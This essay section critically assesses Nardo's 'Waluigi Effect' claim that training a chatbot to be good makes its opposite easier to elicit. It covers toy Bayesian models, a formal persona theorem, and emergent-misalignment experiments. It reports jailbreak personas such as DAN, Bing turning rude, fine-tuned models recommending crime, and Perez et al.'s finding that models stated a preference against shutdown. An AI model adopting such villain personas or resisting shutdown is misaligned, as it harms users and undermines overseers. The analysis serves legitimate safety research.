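The formula shows that small differences in reward can matter a great deal. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that one source of these differences is typicality bias, meaning that people who compare answers tend to prefer text that feels familiar. They base this on findings from cognitive psychology and report the bias in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarizes the result by saying that raters lean toward answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicts the raters' choices perfectly will learn this preference too, and collecting more ratings won't remove it.

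To see the effect, suppose the reward is the answer's true quality q(y) plus a familiarity bonus, α log π_ref(y). The optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(q(y)/β)

Training changes the relative probabilities of two equally good answers. If one starts out three times as likely as the other and the bias is α = 0.1, it becomes about 5 times as likely with a penalty of β = 0.2 and 729 times as likely with β = 0.02. Even a slight bias can therefore make one answer dominate when the penalty is weak.

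*Verbalized Sampling* presents raters' preference for familiar answers as a cause in the data, whereas other work attributes the loss of diversity to the algorithm. Both matter in the formula, since the bonus for familiar answers comes from the raters and β determines how much training amplifies it. Choosing examples by their ratings, as FeedME did, would also favor familiar answers, so the effect doesn't require reinforcement learning.

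Typicality bias doesn't explain everything janus saw. Among equally good answers, raters' preference for those with high probability under a base model acts like a lower temperature, which never changes how the answers rank by probability. But text-davinci-002's ranking of random integers looked unrelated to the ranking in either untuned model that janus checked, so its preference for 97 probably had some other source, such as the particular examples in the training data.

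Zhang and colleagues also offer a remedy that needs no retraining, which is to ask the model for several answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. If this restores variety, the model must still be able to produce the alternatives it leaves out by default. That conflicts with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but they had tested only removing the chain of thought. Giving both kinds of prompt to every Olmo 3 checkpoint would show how much of the measured loss users can reverse by changing the prompt.

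## The Waluigi effect as a theoretical argument

A tuned model can keep the ability to write things it no longer writes by default, so training a chatbot to be polite might leave some way of making it rude. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on 3 March 2023, Nardo made the stronger claim that the training makes rudeness easier to elicit than before.

The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, where Waluigi is the mean rival of Mario's brother Luigi. Nardo calls a simulacrum (a character the model is simulating) a luigi if it really has the desirable property. A waluigi has the opposite property but may act like a luigi for a long time.

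### A chatbot as a mixture of characters

Nardo starts from the fact that a good predictor of internet text will repeat the internet's mistakes. For example, it will output that red angers a bull, because people usually write that. Users can get better answers by opening the prompt with a description of the speaker as smart and honest, since such characters are more often right. Nardo calls this flattery and warns that too much of it backfires. A character with an IQ of 9000 almost certainly comes from bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes whenever the plot needs one. Adding an assurance that the story is true doesn't help, because fiction contains such assurances too.

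Simulator theory expresses this as a weighted average. If x is the text so far and w is a possible next token, then

P(w | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · P(w | x, s)

where s runs over the characters who could be speaking. Each new token shifts the weights P(s | x) by Bayes' rule, toward the characters most likely to have written it. Nardo calls the mixture a "superposition", but the argument needs only ordinary probability.

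The main example is a chatbot called Bob. In the prompt, another character tells Bob that Bob hates croissants, and Bob enthusiastically agrees. A reader might believe him, or might suspect that he lives under a tyranny and is hiding his love of croissants from the authorities. Nardo argues that a language model keeps both possibilities open, so Bob is part luigi and part waluigi.

This example involves no training, although the claim is about training. Nardo treats fine-tuning, RLHF and prompting as interchangeable ways of picking out a character. But a prompt only gives the model more text to interpret, whereas training changes the model's probabilities and can make pro-croissant replies less likely in every situation it covers. An argument about how readers interpret Bob applies to a trained chatbot only if training works much like a longer prompt.

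### Three reasons to expect an opposite

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* offers three explanations, which Nardo regards as the same one in different words.

People tend to make rules against things that already happen. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had trouble with people discussing them, and a country with a law against motorbike gangs probably has motorbike gangs. According to Nardo, a model learns that rules and violations occur together and extends the pattern to rules it has never seen.

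The correlation is real, but it depends on what the reader knew before seeing the rule. Suppose one forum in 1,000 discusses pink elephants, but among forums that ban the topic, one in five does. Reading the ban then makes it 200 times as likely that the forum discusses them. Fine-tuning usually supplies different evidence, in the form of thousands of replies that follow a rule without mentioning it. Someone who read thousands of a forum's threads and found no mention of pink elephants would conclude that its members don't discuss them.

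**Traits are complex, but their signs are simple.** Nardo describes a character as a list of traits, each with a number for its direction and strength. ChatGPT's list might include polite at +0.8, racist at −0.7 and deceitful at −0.2. Defining politeness takes a lot of information, while reversing it takes only a minus sign. Nardo puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description:

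K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi)

Once training has done the hard work of specifying the luigi, a user needs only a few more bits to get the waluigi.

One commenter objected that complexity depends on the language of the description. A language model already has short names for most characters and traits. In one example, a prompt for a conversation with Captain Picard from *Star Trek* took four tokens, and making him evil took one more, so the sign made up a fifth of the description, or a third without the two tokens that set up the conversation. In another example, the sign arguably took more tokens than the traits.

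Nardo had partly anticipated this by suggesting a different measure, "semiotic complexity", which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a character. Nardo expected the two measures to agree up to a constant but admitted that the formal connection was missing. The constant matters because it could easily be larger than the few bits needed to flip a sign.

Under the new measure, it is also less clear that training makes the waluigi easier to elicit. If a base model is rude in 1% of its replies, rudeness has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. If training reduces this to 0.01%, the surprisal rises to 13.3 bits. The waluigi may still be close to the luigi in that their descriptions differ by one word, but the user has to overcome a lower probability of rudeness.

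Nardo's argument is more plausible for a property that would have taken a long prompt to describe to the base model. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to follow a detailed private policy. Before training, a user who wanted the exact opposite would have had to describe it at length. Afterwards, "do the reverse of your policy" might be enough. This doesn't apply to politeness, because the base model had already learned the concept of rudeness. A commenter made the related point that pretraining involves far more steps than fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may only steer the model without changing the concepts it has learned.

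Stories often pair protagonists with antagonists. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs and live modestly, while Cruella de Vil wants money and fur. Nardo argues that readers can often guess the villain's traits by inverting the hero's, and that a model trained on so much fiction can do the same.

But Cruella is a separate character from Roger, who still loves dogs after she arrives. A chatbot normally plays one character, so the claim requires the hero to turn into the villain or to have been the villain all along. Such plots exist, but they are much less common than plots that have a villain. Bob's secret love of croissants and Cruella's arrival are therefore different predictions, though Nardo presents them as the same.

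All three explanations give some reason to think that a model associates a property with its opposite, but none includes a comparison of the model before and after training. One commenter thought Nardo had the effect backwards. In the commenter's view, OpenAI's training made ChatGPT less likely to be mean in nearly all circumstances, and the remaining cases attracted attention because they had become rare.

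### Does the waluigi always come out?

Even if training did make the opposite easier to elicit, the opposite wouldn't necessarily appear without anyone asking for it. Nardo argues separately that it would, conjecturing that waluigis are attractors.

The argument depends on an asymmetry. A waluigi pretends to be a luigi, so nothing a luigi would say can rule the waluigi out. But a luigi that sincerely hates croissants would never praise one, so a single word of praise removes the luigi from the mixture for good. Because there is some chance of this at every step, Nardo concludes that the chatbot will turn into a waluigi if the conversation goes on long enough.

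Nardo uses "attractor" to mean what mathematicians call an absorbing state, which a process can enter but never leave. This differs from the kind of attractor that janus described.

A commenter pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow, and another supplied a toy model to show why. Luigi always says A. Waluigi says A or B with equal probability. At the start, each is equally likely to be the speaker. Every A is twice as likely to come from Luigi as from Waluigi, so it doubles the odds in Luigi's favor. After n of them in a row,

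P(Waluigi) = 1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

The chance that the next output is B is half of that.

| Number of As so far | Probability of Waluigi | Chance that B comes next | Chance that B would have appeared by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 16.7% | 25% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 10% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1.5% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 0.05% | 49.95% |

The chance of ever seeing a B approaches 50% but never exceeds it, because the risk at each step, though never zero, shrinks fast enough to keep the total bounded. Drawing one token at a time and updating after each gives the same results as choosing a character at the start and keeping it, so a chatbot that starts out 50% Waluigi eventually reveals itself as Waluigi half the time.

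Nardo also appealed to the asymmetry of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the toy model, a single B is infinitely strong evidence against Luigi, while each A is only one bit of evidence against Waluigi, but those bits add up. An A would provide no evidence against Waluigi only if he imitated Luigi perfectly, and then he would never say B.

When another commenter worked through a similar example, Nardo agreed and called the post's argument "sloppy". For an ideal Bayesian predictor with unlimited memory, each character's weight is a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next step equals its current value. In the toy model, Luigi's weight starts at 1/2, then either rises to 2/3 with 75% probability or falls to 0 with 25% probability, so its expected value is still 1/2.

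### A predictor that forgets

Real language models can consider only the text that fits in their context window, so in a long conversation the earliest text drops out. Several commenters used this limit to rescue Nardo's conclusion.

Suppose the model's context window holds only the last ten tokens. Ten As reduce Waluigi's probability to 1/1,025, but the eleventh pushes the first out of the window, so the probability can't fall any further. From then on, B has a 1 in 2,050 chance of coming next at every step, so it will eventually appear, after 2,050 steps on average.

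The wait is 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 steps for a window of n tokens, so each extra token of memory roughly doubles it:

| Window | Lowest probability of Waluigi | Average wait for B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 1 in 33 | 66 steps |
| 10 tokens | 1 in 1,025 | 2,050 steps |
| 20 tokens | 1 in 1.05 million | 2.1 million steps |
| 50 tokens | 1 in 1.1 quadrillion | 2.3 quadrillion steps |

Chatbots in 2023 had context windows of thousands of tokens. Under these assumptions, "eventually" would mean far longer than the age of the universe.

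The numbers depend heavily on how often Waluigi says B, though. If he says it only once in 1,000 tokens, each A is very weak evidence against him. A window of 1,000 tokens would then leave his probability at 27%, and B would appear after about 3,700 more steps on average. With a window of 4,000 tokens, the average wait would be about 56,000 steps. So limited memory could matter in practice, but only for a waluigi that rarely says B and starts out with a substantial share of the mixture.

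Luigi can also return when a B drops out of the ten-token window. In the original toy model, Waluigi still says A half the time after his first B. If he says ten As in a row, the window no longer contains a B, and Luigi's probability returns to 1,024/1,025. This takes 2,046 steps on average, almost exactly as long as the wait for a B, so over a long run the window contains a B about half the time. To make Waluigi permanent, the commenter who proposed the window had to add the assumption that Waluigi says only B after his first B.

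Nardo also defended the conjecture by suggesting that training has already eliminated waluigis that say A or B at random, and that those that remain are deceptive from the start, each waiting for a different trigger phrase. They lose no weight while they wait, since they behave exactly like a luigi. But then the length of the conversation no longer matters, because a waluigi stays hidden until a user supplies its trigger phrase or the chatbot happens to write it.

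Replying to the point about context windows, Nardo proposed being "less dramatic" than in the post and wrote that the transitions "aren't inevitable". The model could also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word forever. Another commenter said that most attractors in generated text are endless repetition, which an analysis based on plots and characters wouldn't predict. Nardo also wondered whether "attractor" was the right word for the idea that a luigi's weight grows slowly and can fall again, while a waluigi's can jump to 100% in one token and stay there.

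Whether a fallen luigi stays bad depends on the stories the model has learned from. Fiction has plenty of reformed villains and heroes who pretend to be bad, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*. Nardo replied that such double agents probably have little weight in the mixture, and that they would still say forbidden things while undercover. Another commenter thought that a fallen luigi would seldom recover, because stories in which a good character turns bad and then good again are rare. But once the original fall is no longer in the context window, the remaining text shows only a bad character, and stories in which a bad character turns good are more common.

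The commenters' informal tests gave little support to a one-way process. One got a single harmful reply from ChatGPT, but further requests brought back the usual assistant. Another used a story prompt about a character called VAUNT, who often took over the world by force and then, about half the time, became benevolent around the thirtieth event. Only a few people ran these tests, with prompts they chose themselves, but such recoveries should be very rare if the conjecture is correct.

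### Polite Bing and rude Bing

Nardo's observational evidence for the conjecture came from Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot also known as Sydney. Nardo pointed to a list of conversations in which Bing switched from polite to rude, and said that it never switched back. One would expect this if rude people are sometimes polite but polite people are never rude.

However, the conversations came from a collection of examples of Bing behaving badly. People share a chat when it goes wrong, and they often stop soon afterwards, leaving little chance to see Bing become polite again. Suppose that once Bing became rude, each reply had a 10% chance of being the one where it became polite again, and the shared transcripts ended two replies after the outburst. Then 81% of them would show no recovery, even though every conversation would recover if it went on long enough.

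A commenter noted that in one of Nardo's main examples, an argument about showings of *Avatar*, the user never tried to steer Bing back to being helpful. The commenter found the evidence from Bing mixed, because in some conversations Bing returned to being a fairly normal assistant and needed coaxing to misbehave again.

Another, simpler explanation for a long run of rude replies is that a model that predicts text tends to continue a quarrel once one is in its context. This doesn't require a character who was pretending to be polite beforehand. To distinguish the two explanations, someone could insert a rude reply into an otherwise polite conversation and compare what follows with what follows a rude reply that Bing wrote unprompted. If Bing behaved the same way in both cases, the hidden waluigi would add nothing to the explanation.

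### Does RLHF make it worse?

Nardo's other strong claim is that RLHF can't eliminate deceptive waluigis and may be making chatbots worse. Nardo meant this to explain Bing's behavior too, but commenters suspected that Bing had received little or no RLHF, which would make it an example of a chatbot behaving badly without much RLHF.

The theoretical argument is that raters can judge only what a chatbot writes. A waluigi who always gives the approved answer earns as much reward as a luigi, so RLHF "selects for the waluigi along with the luigi". One commenter restated this by supposing that a chatbot is equally likely to be Luigi, Waluigi or Bowser, the openly villainous character in the Mario games. RLHF removes Bowser, which leaves Luigi and Waluigi with a probability of one half each.

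Waluigi's share has risen from a third to a half, but so has Luigi's. The ratio between them hasn't changed, as the formula for the RLHF optimum predicts when their rewards are equal. The chatbot has also lost Bowser, who misbehaved openly. Anyone claiming that it has become worse overall would have to show that Waluigi's extra share does more harm than Bowser did.

A waluigi who sometimes breaks character during training becomes less likely relative to Luigi. If he breaks character once in 100 answers, 100,000 training answers will contain about 1,000 slips for the reward model to penalize. If he does so once in a million, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing even one. So RLHF should remove careless waluigis and leave the careful ones about as likely as before. That would be a serious limitation of RLHF, but it would not mean that RLHF makes the problem worse.

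Commenters pressed Nardo for a process that would strengthen the waluigi relative to the luigi. Nardo suggested imagining 1,000 simulacra, some of which RLHF kills for bad behavior, so that the survivors learn to be deceptive. Nardo added that readers could probably ignore this if it couldn't be restated in terms of how networks learn. One commenter replied that training doesn't work this way, and another explained that fine-tuning gradually adjusts a single set of beliefs rather than choosing among separate characters, who couldn't watch one another die anyway.

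A different commenter proposed a more concrete mechanism. Suppose part of a network produces good behavior when an internal signal X is positive and the opposite behavior when X is negative. If X is always positive during RLHF, training will strengthen the connection between X and good behavior without correcting what happens when X is negative. An unusual prompt could later make X negative and bring out the opposite behavior at full strength.

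The commenter had checked parts of this idea. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has some neurons that normally take only small negative values, and the right prompt can make them positive. An agent that had learned to balance a pole on a cart became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its value in training. But someone pointed out that this was only incompetence, whereas a true waluigi would have to knock the pole over skillfully. The commenter hadn't found a complete example and didn't have access to the weights of an RLHF model to look for one.

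Nardo also cited two sources as preliminary evidence that RLHF draws models into attractors such as waluigis. In experiments by Perez and colleagues, some worrying stated preferences became more common with larger models and more RLHF. The other source was janus's work on mode collapse, but three and a half months before Nardo's post, janus had withdrawn the claim that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. A commenter pointed out the error. Nardo had thanked janus for comments on the post, though janus may not have commented on this passage.

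Nardo doubted how similar the two phenomena were and included janus's results only "for completeness". The correction did not affect janus's examples of models that OpenAI had actually optimized against a reward, but these are poor evidence for a waluigi. The wedding-party model, for instance, showed an excess of the rewarded property, not its opposite. Even if RLHF did deepen attractors, this case suggests that a model would get stuck in an exaggerated form of the luigi.

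Nardo's remaining evidence was that jailbreaks succeed, which shows that safety training has gaps but not that the training created them.

### A formal model of Luigi and Waluigi

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) offer a mathematical version of the effect. They describe it as an empirical phenomenon, citing Nardo's post among others, and look for conditions under which strengthening a good persona must also strengthen its opposite.

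They represent each persona i as a probability distribution Pᵢ over a finite set of outcomes, such as the possible next tokens. Every outcome has a probability above zero. The language model combines the personas by logarithmic pooling, a weighted geometric average:

P(o) = (1/Z) · Πᵢ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

The weights βᵢ add up to 1, and Z normalizes the probabilities so that they also add up to 1. Lee and colleagues favor this rule partly because networks add scores before applying softmax, which is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

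With logarithmic pooling, a persona that gives an outcome a very low probability can pull the combined probability much closer to zero than it could in the commenters' toy model, which uses a mixture. Suppose Luigi gives B a probability of 0.1%, Waluigi gives it 50%, and they have equal weights. The mixture, which is an ordinary average, gives B a probability of about 25%, while logarithmic pooling gives it about 3%.

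Lee and colleagues treat log Pᵢ(o) as the value that persona i places on outcome o. They call a group of personas strictly unanimous if each one expects a higher value under the combined distribution than under its own. They prove that strict unanimity is impossible with an ordinary average or with only two outcomes, so it can't occur in the toy model with A and B. It can occur with three or more outcomes under logarithmic pooling, and it persists under sufficiently small changes to the combined distribution. They study training that changes the model only slightly for this reason and because fine-tuning often includes a KL penalty.

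To compare personas, they define a profile

vᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o) − E_P[log Pᵢ]

where E_P is the average under the combined distribution. The overlap between two personas is

⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ = Σ P(o) · vᵢ(o) · vⱼ(o)

A persona is anti-aligned with Luigi if its overlap with him is negative. When training changes the weights slightly and turns P into P′, the effect on each outcome is approximately

log(P′(o) / P(o)) ≈ Σ Δβᵢ · vᵢ(o)

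Suppose Luigi's weight rises by δ, but the root-mean-square size of the resulting overall change must not exceed ε. Luigi's increase alone would produce a change of size δ‖v_L‖, where ‖v_L‖ is the size of his profile. If that exceeds ε, the other weights must cancel part of it, which can happen if an anti-aligned persona gains weight or if a persona resembling Luigi loses it. The theorem puts a lower limit on the first effect after allowing for the second.

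For the case with a single anti-aligned persona, W, and no loss of weight among the rest, Lee and colleagues derive a simpler limit. Leaving out a small error term, it is

Δβ_W ≥ (δ‖v_L‖² − ε‖v_L‖) / |⟨v_W, v_L⟩|

With δ = 0.1, ‖v_L‖ = 1, ε = 0.02 and an overlap of −0.5, Waluigi's weight would have to rise by at least 0.16.

But this simpler case contradicts itself whenever the limit is positive. The weights must add up to 1, so if Luigi and Waluigi together gain 0.26, the other personas must lose 0.26, which the assumptions don't allow. One fix is to let personas with exactly zero overlap with Luigi lose weight, though Lee and colleagues count those personas as aligned. The general theorem doesn't have this problem, but it allows a persona similar to Luigi to lose weight without Waluigi gaining any.

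The result is also narrower than Nardo's claim because the condition on ε restricts it to training that increases Luigi's weight substantially but barely changes what the model does. If developers allow a change as large as Luigi's increase would naturally cause, the limit falls to zero or below, so Waluigi's weight need not grow. When the condition holds, bad behavior can't increase much either. To first order, the probability of a set of bad outcomes A can change by at most ε√(P(A)(1 − P(A))). If P(A) starts at 1% and ε is 0.02, it can rise only to about 1.2%, whatever happens to Waluigi's weight. Lee and colleagues don't define how easy a persona is to elicit, so the theorem doesn't establish that Waluigi becomes easier to elicit.

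The paper also proves a result called Waluigi shattering. For a given limit on how far the model may move, bringing out the anti-aligned persona and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than only strengthening Luigi does. A plausible intuition is that developers who can push against Waluigi directly have an extra direction in which to adjust the model. Like the theorem about Waluigi's weight, this is a first-order result about small changes, so it doesn't show that developers could bring out a harmful persona in a real model and then remove it cleanly.

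The model describes a single prediction, with the previous text held fixed, so it can't support the conjecture that long conversations end in a waluigi. Lee and colleagues call their analysis a "theoretical baseline". They say that Luigi and Waluigi are heuristic names for components of the probability model, and that these components needn't correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

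Those components aren't unique. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution of the kind they consider can be split into any number of different personas. For example, pooling a model's distributions at temperatures 2 and 2/3 in equal parts gives its distribution at temperature 1. Unless the distribution is uniform, these two personas have a positive overlap, so there is no Waluigi. Splitting the same distribution into one persona that strongly favors some outcomes and one that strongly disfavors them does produce a Waluigi. Nardo raised the same problem for simulator theory in the comments on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, writing that without a preferred way to divide a model into simulacra, the theory is "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial".

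## Experiments that bear on the Waluigi effect

Nardo's main claim is that training a model to have a property makes the opposite property easier to elicit than it was before. Transcripts of Bing or ChatGPT misbehaving can't show this, because they all come from models that had already gone through this training.

### What a direct test needs

Researchers could train one copy of a base model on 10,000 polite answers and a second copy on answers to the same prompts that are equally long, correct and well organized, but neither polite nor rude. They could then try to make each copy rude and record how much effort it takes.

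The neutral copy matters because comparing the polite model with a base model would be misleading. Asked for an insult, a base model may just reply with more requests for insults, while any model that has learned to follow instructions may write the insult. The polite model would then look easier to turn rude than the base model, even if its politeness training had made rudeness less likely.

"Effort" could mean several things, and Nardo's post makes a prediction about each:

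| Method | What to record | Nardo's prediction for the polite copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Share of rude answers to a fixed set of prompts that ask for rudeness | Higher than in the neutral copy |
| Further training | Number of rude examples needed before half the answers are rude | Lower than in the neutral copy |
| Long conversations | Share that turn rude unprompted, and share of those that turn polite again | More turn rude, and almost none turn back |

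The test wouldn't be expensive. If the neutral copy were rude in 20% of its answers and the polite copy in 25%, about 1,100 answers from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would also need several pairs of copies with different random seeds, since two training runs on the same data can produce different models.

A brief search turned up no published experiment with this design. The October 2026 study by Dierking and colleagues comes closest to the prompting test. If Nardo is right, training a model toward individualism, for example, should make it easier to prompt for collectivist answers, but they found that it became harder.

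That study compared models with their earlier versions, not with a neutral copy, and its questions were multiple choice. The result is still evidence against the general claim, because Nardo's argument that a sign is easy to flip applies to any trait, and Nardo's own example was a dislike of croissants. It leaves open whether good and evil are a special case, since collectivism isn't the villainous version of individualism.

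### The questionnaire evidence that Nardo cited

Nardo's experimental evidence came from a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues. They used questions written by language models to test models that varied in size and amount of RLHF. According to a summary quoted in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, the models expressed a preference not to be shut down and a willingness to coordinate with other AIs, among other things. Most of these tendencies grew with model size and the number of RLHF steps. In the comments, Nardo went further and said the study showed that RLHF made simulacra more deceptive.

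A commenter disagreed because the study usually had the model answer with a single token, yes or no, to indicate whether it would make a given statement, so there was no conversation in which a polite character could turn into a rude one. The commenter also pointed out that the stated desire for self-replication fell with RLHF. Agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and extroversion rose, while neuroticism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism fell. One would expect these changes from training a model to be helpful, and the commenter saw no sign of a reversal.

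The personality scores don't refute Nardo either. A waluigi pretending to be a luigi would give the same answers as a luigi. The study measured models' default self-descriptions, while the Waluigi effect concerns what a user can elicit. It would have been much more relevant to ask the same questions after a prompt requesting a bad character, at each number of RLHF steps.

A stated preference against shutdown also may not be the opposite of anything the developers trained for. An assistant very keen to help might state the same preference, which would make it an exaggerated luigi.

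### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result the researchers called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that it was "a totally accidental finding".

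Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then asked every copy 44 questions that might reveal bad intentions. Another model graded the replies, counting only those that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

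All the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the sets of correct answers did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

This result supports one part of Nardo's theory, that a model represents a character as a bundle of traits. Learning to give bad advice about cars changed what the model said about crime, so the traits change together to some extent. But the model got worse after training on bad examples, which can't show that good examples make bad behavior easier to reach. The copies trained on correct answers are closer to Nardo's case. They showed no misalignment by default, but they weren't tested on how they respond to someone trying to corrupt them.

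Two other results involved harmless training data. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent after five to ten steps of fine-tuning on ordinary human-written text. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that training models to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not.

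The recorder solo results fit simulator theory fairly well. If people who express perverse tastes online are also more likely to be provocative in other ways, a model that infers a character from its answers could become more provocative too. But that is an inference from one trait to related traits, so it gives no reason to expect a model that likes popular music to become easier to turn malicious.

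Nardo also conjectured that a model that has turned bad will stay bad. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that a model trained on insecure code returned to 0% misalignment after further training on 120 examples of secure code. Further training on correct health advice instead brought the misalignment score down to 0.5%, but the resulting model was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

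The bad character was easy to remove, at least by training. We shouldn't compare the 120 examples that removed it directly with the 6,000 that caused it, because 6,000 was the size of the dataset, not the smallest number that would have worked. We also can't infer from re-alignment by training whether a character can recover during a conversation, which is what the conjecture was about.

A simple explanation for the quick recovery is that the fine-tuning covered up OpenAI's earlier training without erasing it. Nardo's Waluigi effect could also be stretched to fit, in reverse, since training the model to be bad left its good opposite easy to elicit. An experiment could help distinguish these explanations by training a base model that had never been an assistant on insecure code, then counting how many good examples it needed to behave well.

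### The same bad training, with and without safety training

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to the further-training version of the direct test. They used the same wrong answers to train both the ordinary, safety-trained GPT-4o and a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. If learning to refuse harmful requests had made a harmful character easier to bring out, the safety-trained version should have become more misaligned than the helpful-only one.

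Safety training made no meaningful difference to how misaligned the models became after supervised fine-tuning. A second comparison used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers in four subjects. It tested two versions of o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before answering, one with safety training and one trained only to be helpful. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one, the reverse of what Nardo's claim predicts.

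The difference between SFT and reinforcement learning makes sense because SFT supplies the bad answers, while reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model produces itself. Suppose a helpful-only model gives malicious advice in one answer out of 20 and a safety-trained model in one out of 1,000. In 10,000 attempts, reinforcement learning has 500 malicious answers to reinforce in the helpful-only model and 10 in the safety-trained one. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the starting model's behavior matters more when the model generates its own training data.

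This is the best evidence here on the effect of safety training, but the helpful-only models weren't a neutral baseline. OpenAI had trained its helpful-only GPT-4o against a reward model to answer every query, and it already scored 7% for misalignment, mainly because of behaviors such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. Both versions had also learned to be assistants. If that shared training created a waluigi, both would have one, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Each version also got a fixed amount of bad training. If that amount was more than enough to make both misaligned, a difference in how easily they became misaligned could have disappeared by the time anyone measured it.

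According to a footnote in the same paper, the helpful-only o3-mini still refuses requests in some subjects, but in those subjects it is often easier to jailbreak than the original. This is weak evidence about prompting because the footnote gives no figures. It is consistent with the reinforcement learning result, though, since the model with more refusal training was often harder to jailbreak.

### Villains in the activations

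To find out why narrow training had such broad effects, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study GPT-4o's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild these lists by adding together a few directions chosen from a very large set. The directions, called latents or features, often correspond to something a person can recognize. The team trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from pre-training text.

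They then compared each latent's average activity before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. To see which of these affected behavior, they steered the model by adding a multiple of one latent's direction to its activations as it wrote. Adding the ten latents with the strongest effects made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them reduced the misalignment of the fine-tuned copies.

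The latent with the strongest effect responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include a fictional villain and a transcript of German airmen joking about shooting at crowds. In the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, the same latent responds most to jailbreaks that ask for an unusual persona, such as "Do Anything Now" (DAN). Nardo had called DAN "the perfect waluigi to ChatGPT's RLHF training", and in this respect anticipated something later found inside a model. There was a similar hint in the reasoning models, whose written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona", to DAN or to "AntiGPT" after training that rewarded wrong answers.

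Reversing the direction of a latent reverses its effect, which resembles Nardo's argument that a character's traits are complex but their signs are simple. A reinforcement learning result also seems to support this argument. The training gave the model only one number per answer, far less information than a full example, yet this was enough to cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

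But Nardo's explanation only works if training the model to behave well did the hard part, which is specifying the character. The autoencoder learned these latents from pre-training text, and the researchers propose that the model acquired its bad personas during pre-training, from the people and characters described in the text. If so, the villain was already available before assistant training. That training may still have made the villain easier to elicit. Researchers could test this by steering the base model and the tuned model with the same latent and comparing how strong the steering has to be before each gives malicious replies.

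The results also don't fit well with the idea that the assistant has a single opposite, which is the same character with its traits reversed. Several of the ten latents involve sarcasm, one involves understatement, and one responds to sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. Steering with the "toxic persona" latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent could cause errors. Obviously wrong training answers tended to activate the sarcasm latents, and subtly wrong answers tended to activate the understatement latent. There seem to be many ways of not being a good assistant, and the training data influence which one appears.

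*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) extended this work to four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features connected with safety and the assistant role. Steering with individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models nearly to normal.

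They also searched one million web documents from an open pre-training dataset for text related to the features that affected behavior. The search repeatedly returned stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This is good evidence for Nardo's claim that a chatbot's bad behavior draws on fiction, but not quite proof, because a document can match a feature without having caused the model to learn it. The obvious test would be to remove such stories from the data, retrain the model and see whether bad examples still cause broad misalignment.

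None of this work found that training a model to behave well strengthens a villainous persona. OpenAI reports that training a misaligned model on correct answers suppresses the persona feature. The theorem by Lee and colleagues doesn't cover this case because re-alignment greatly changes the model's behavior.

### Asking for the bad trait during training

An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that prompting and fine-tuning, which Nardo treated as interchangeable, can work against each other. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. They then repeated the training on the same answers, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model answered in English, often in capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead produced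 a model that answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

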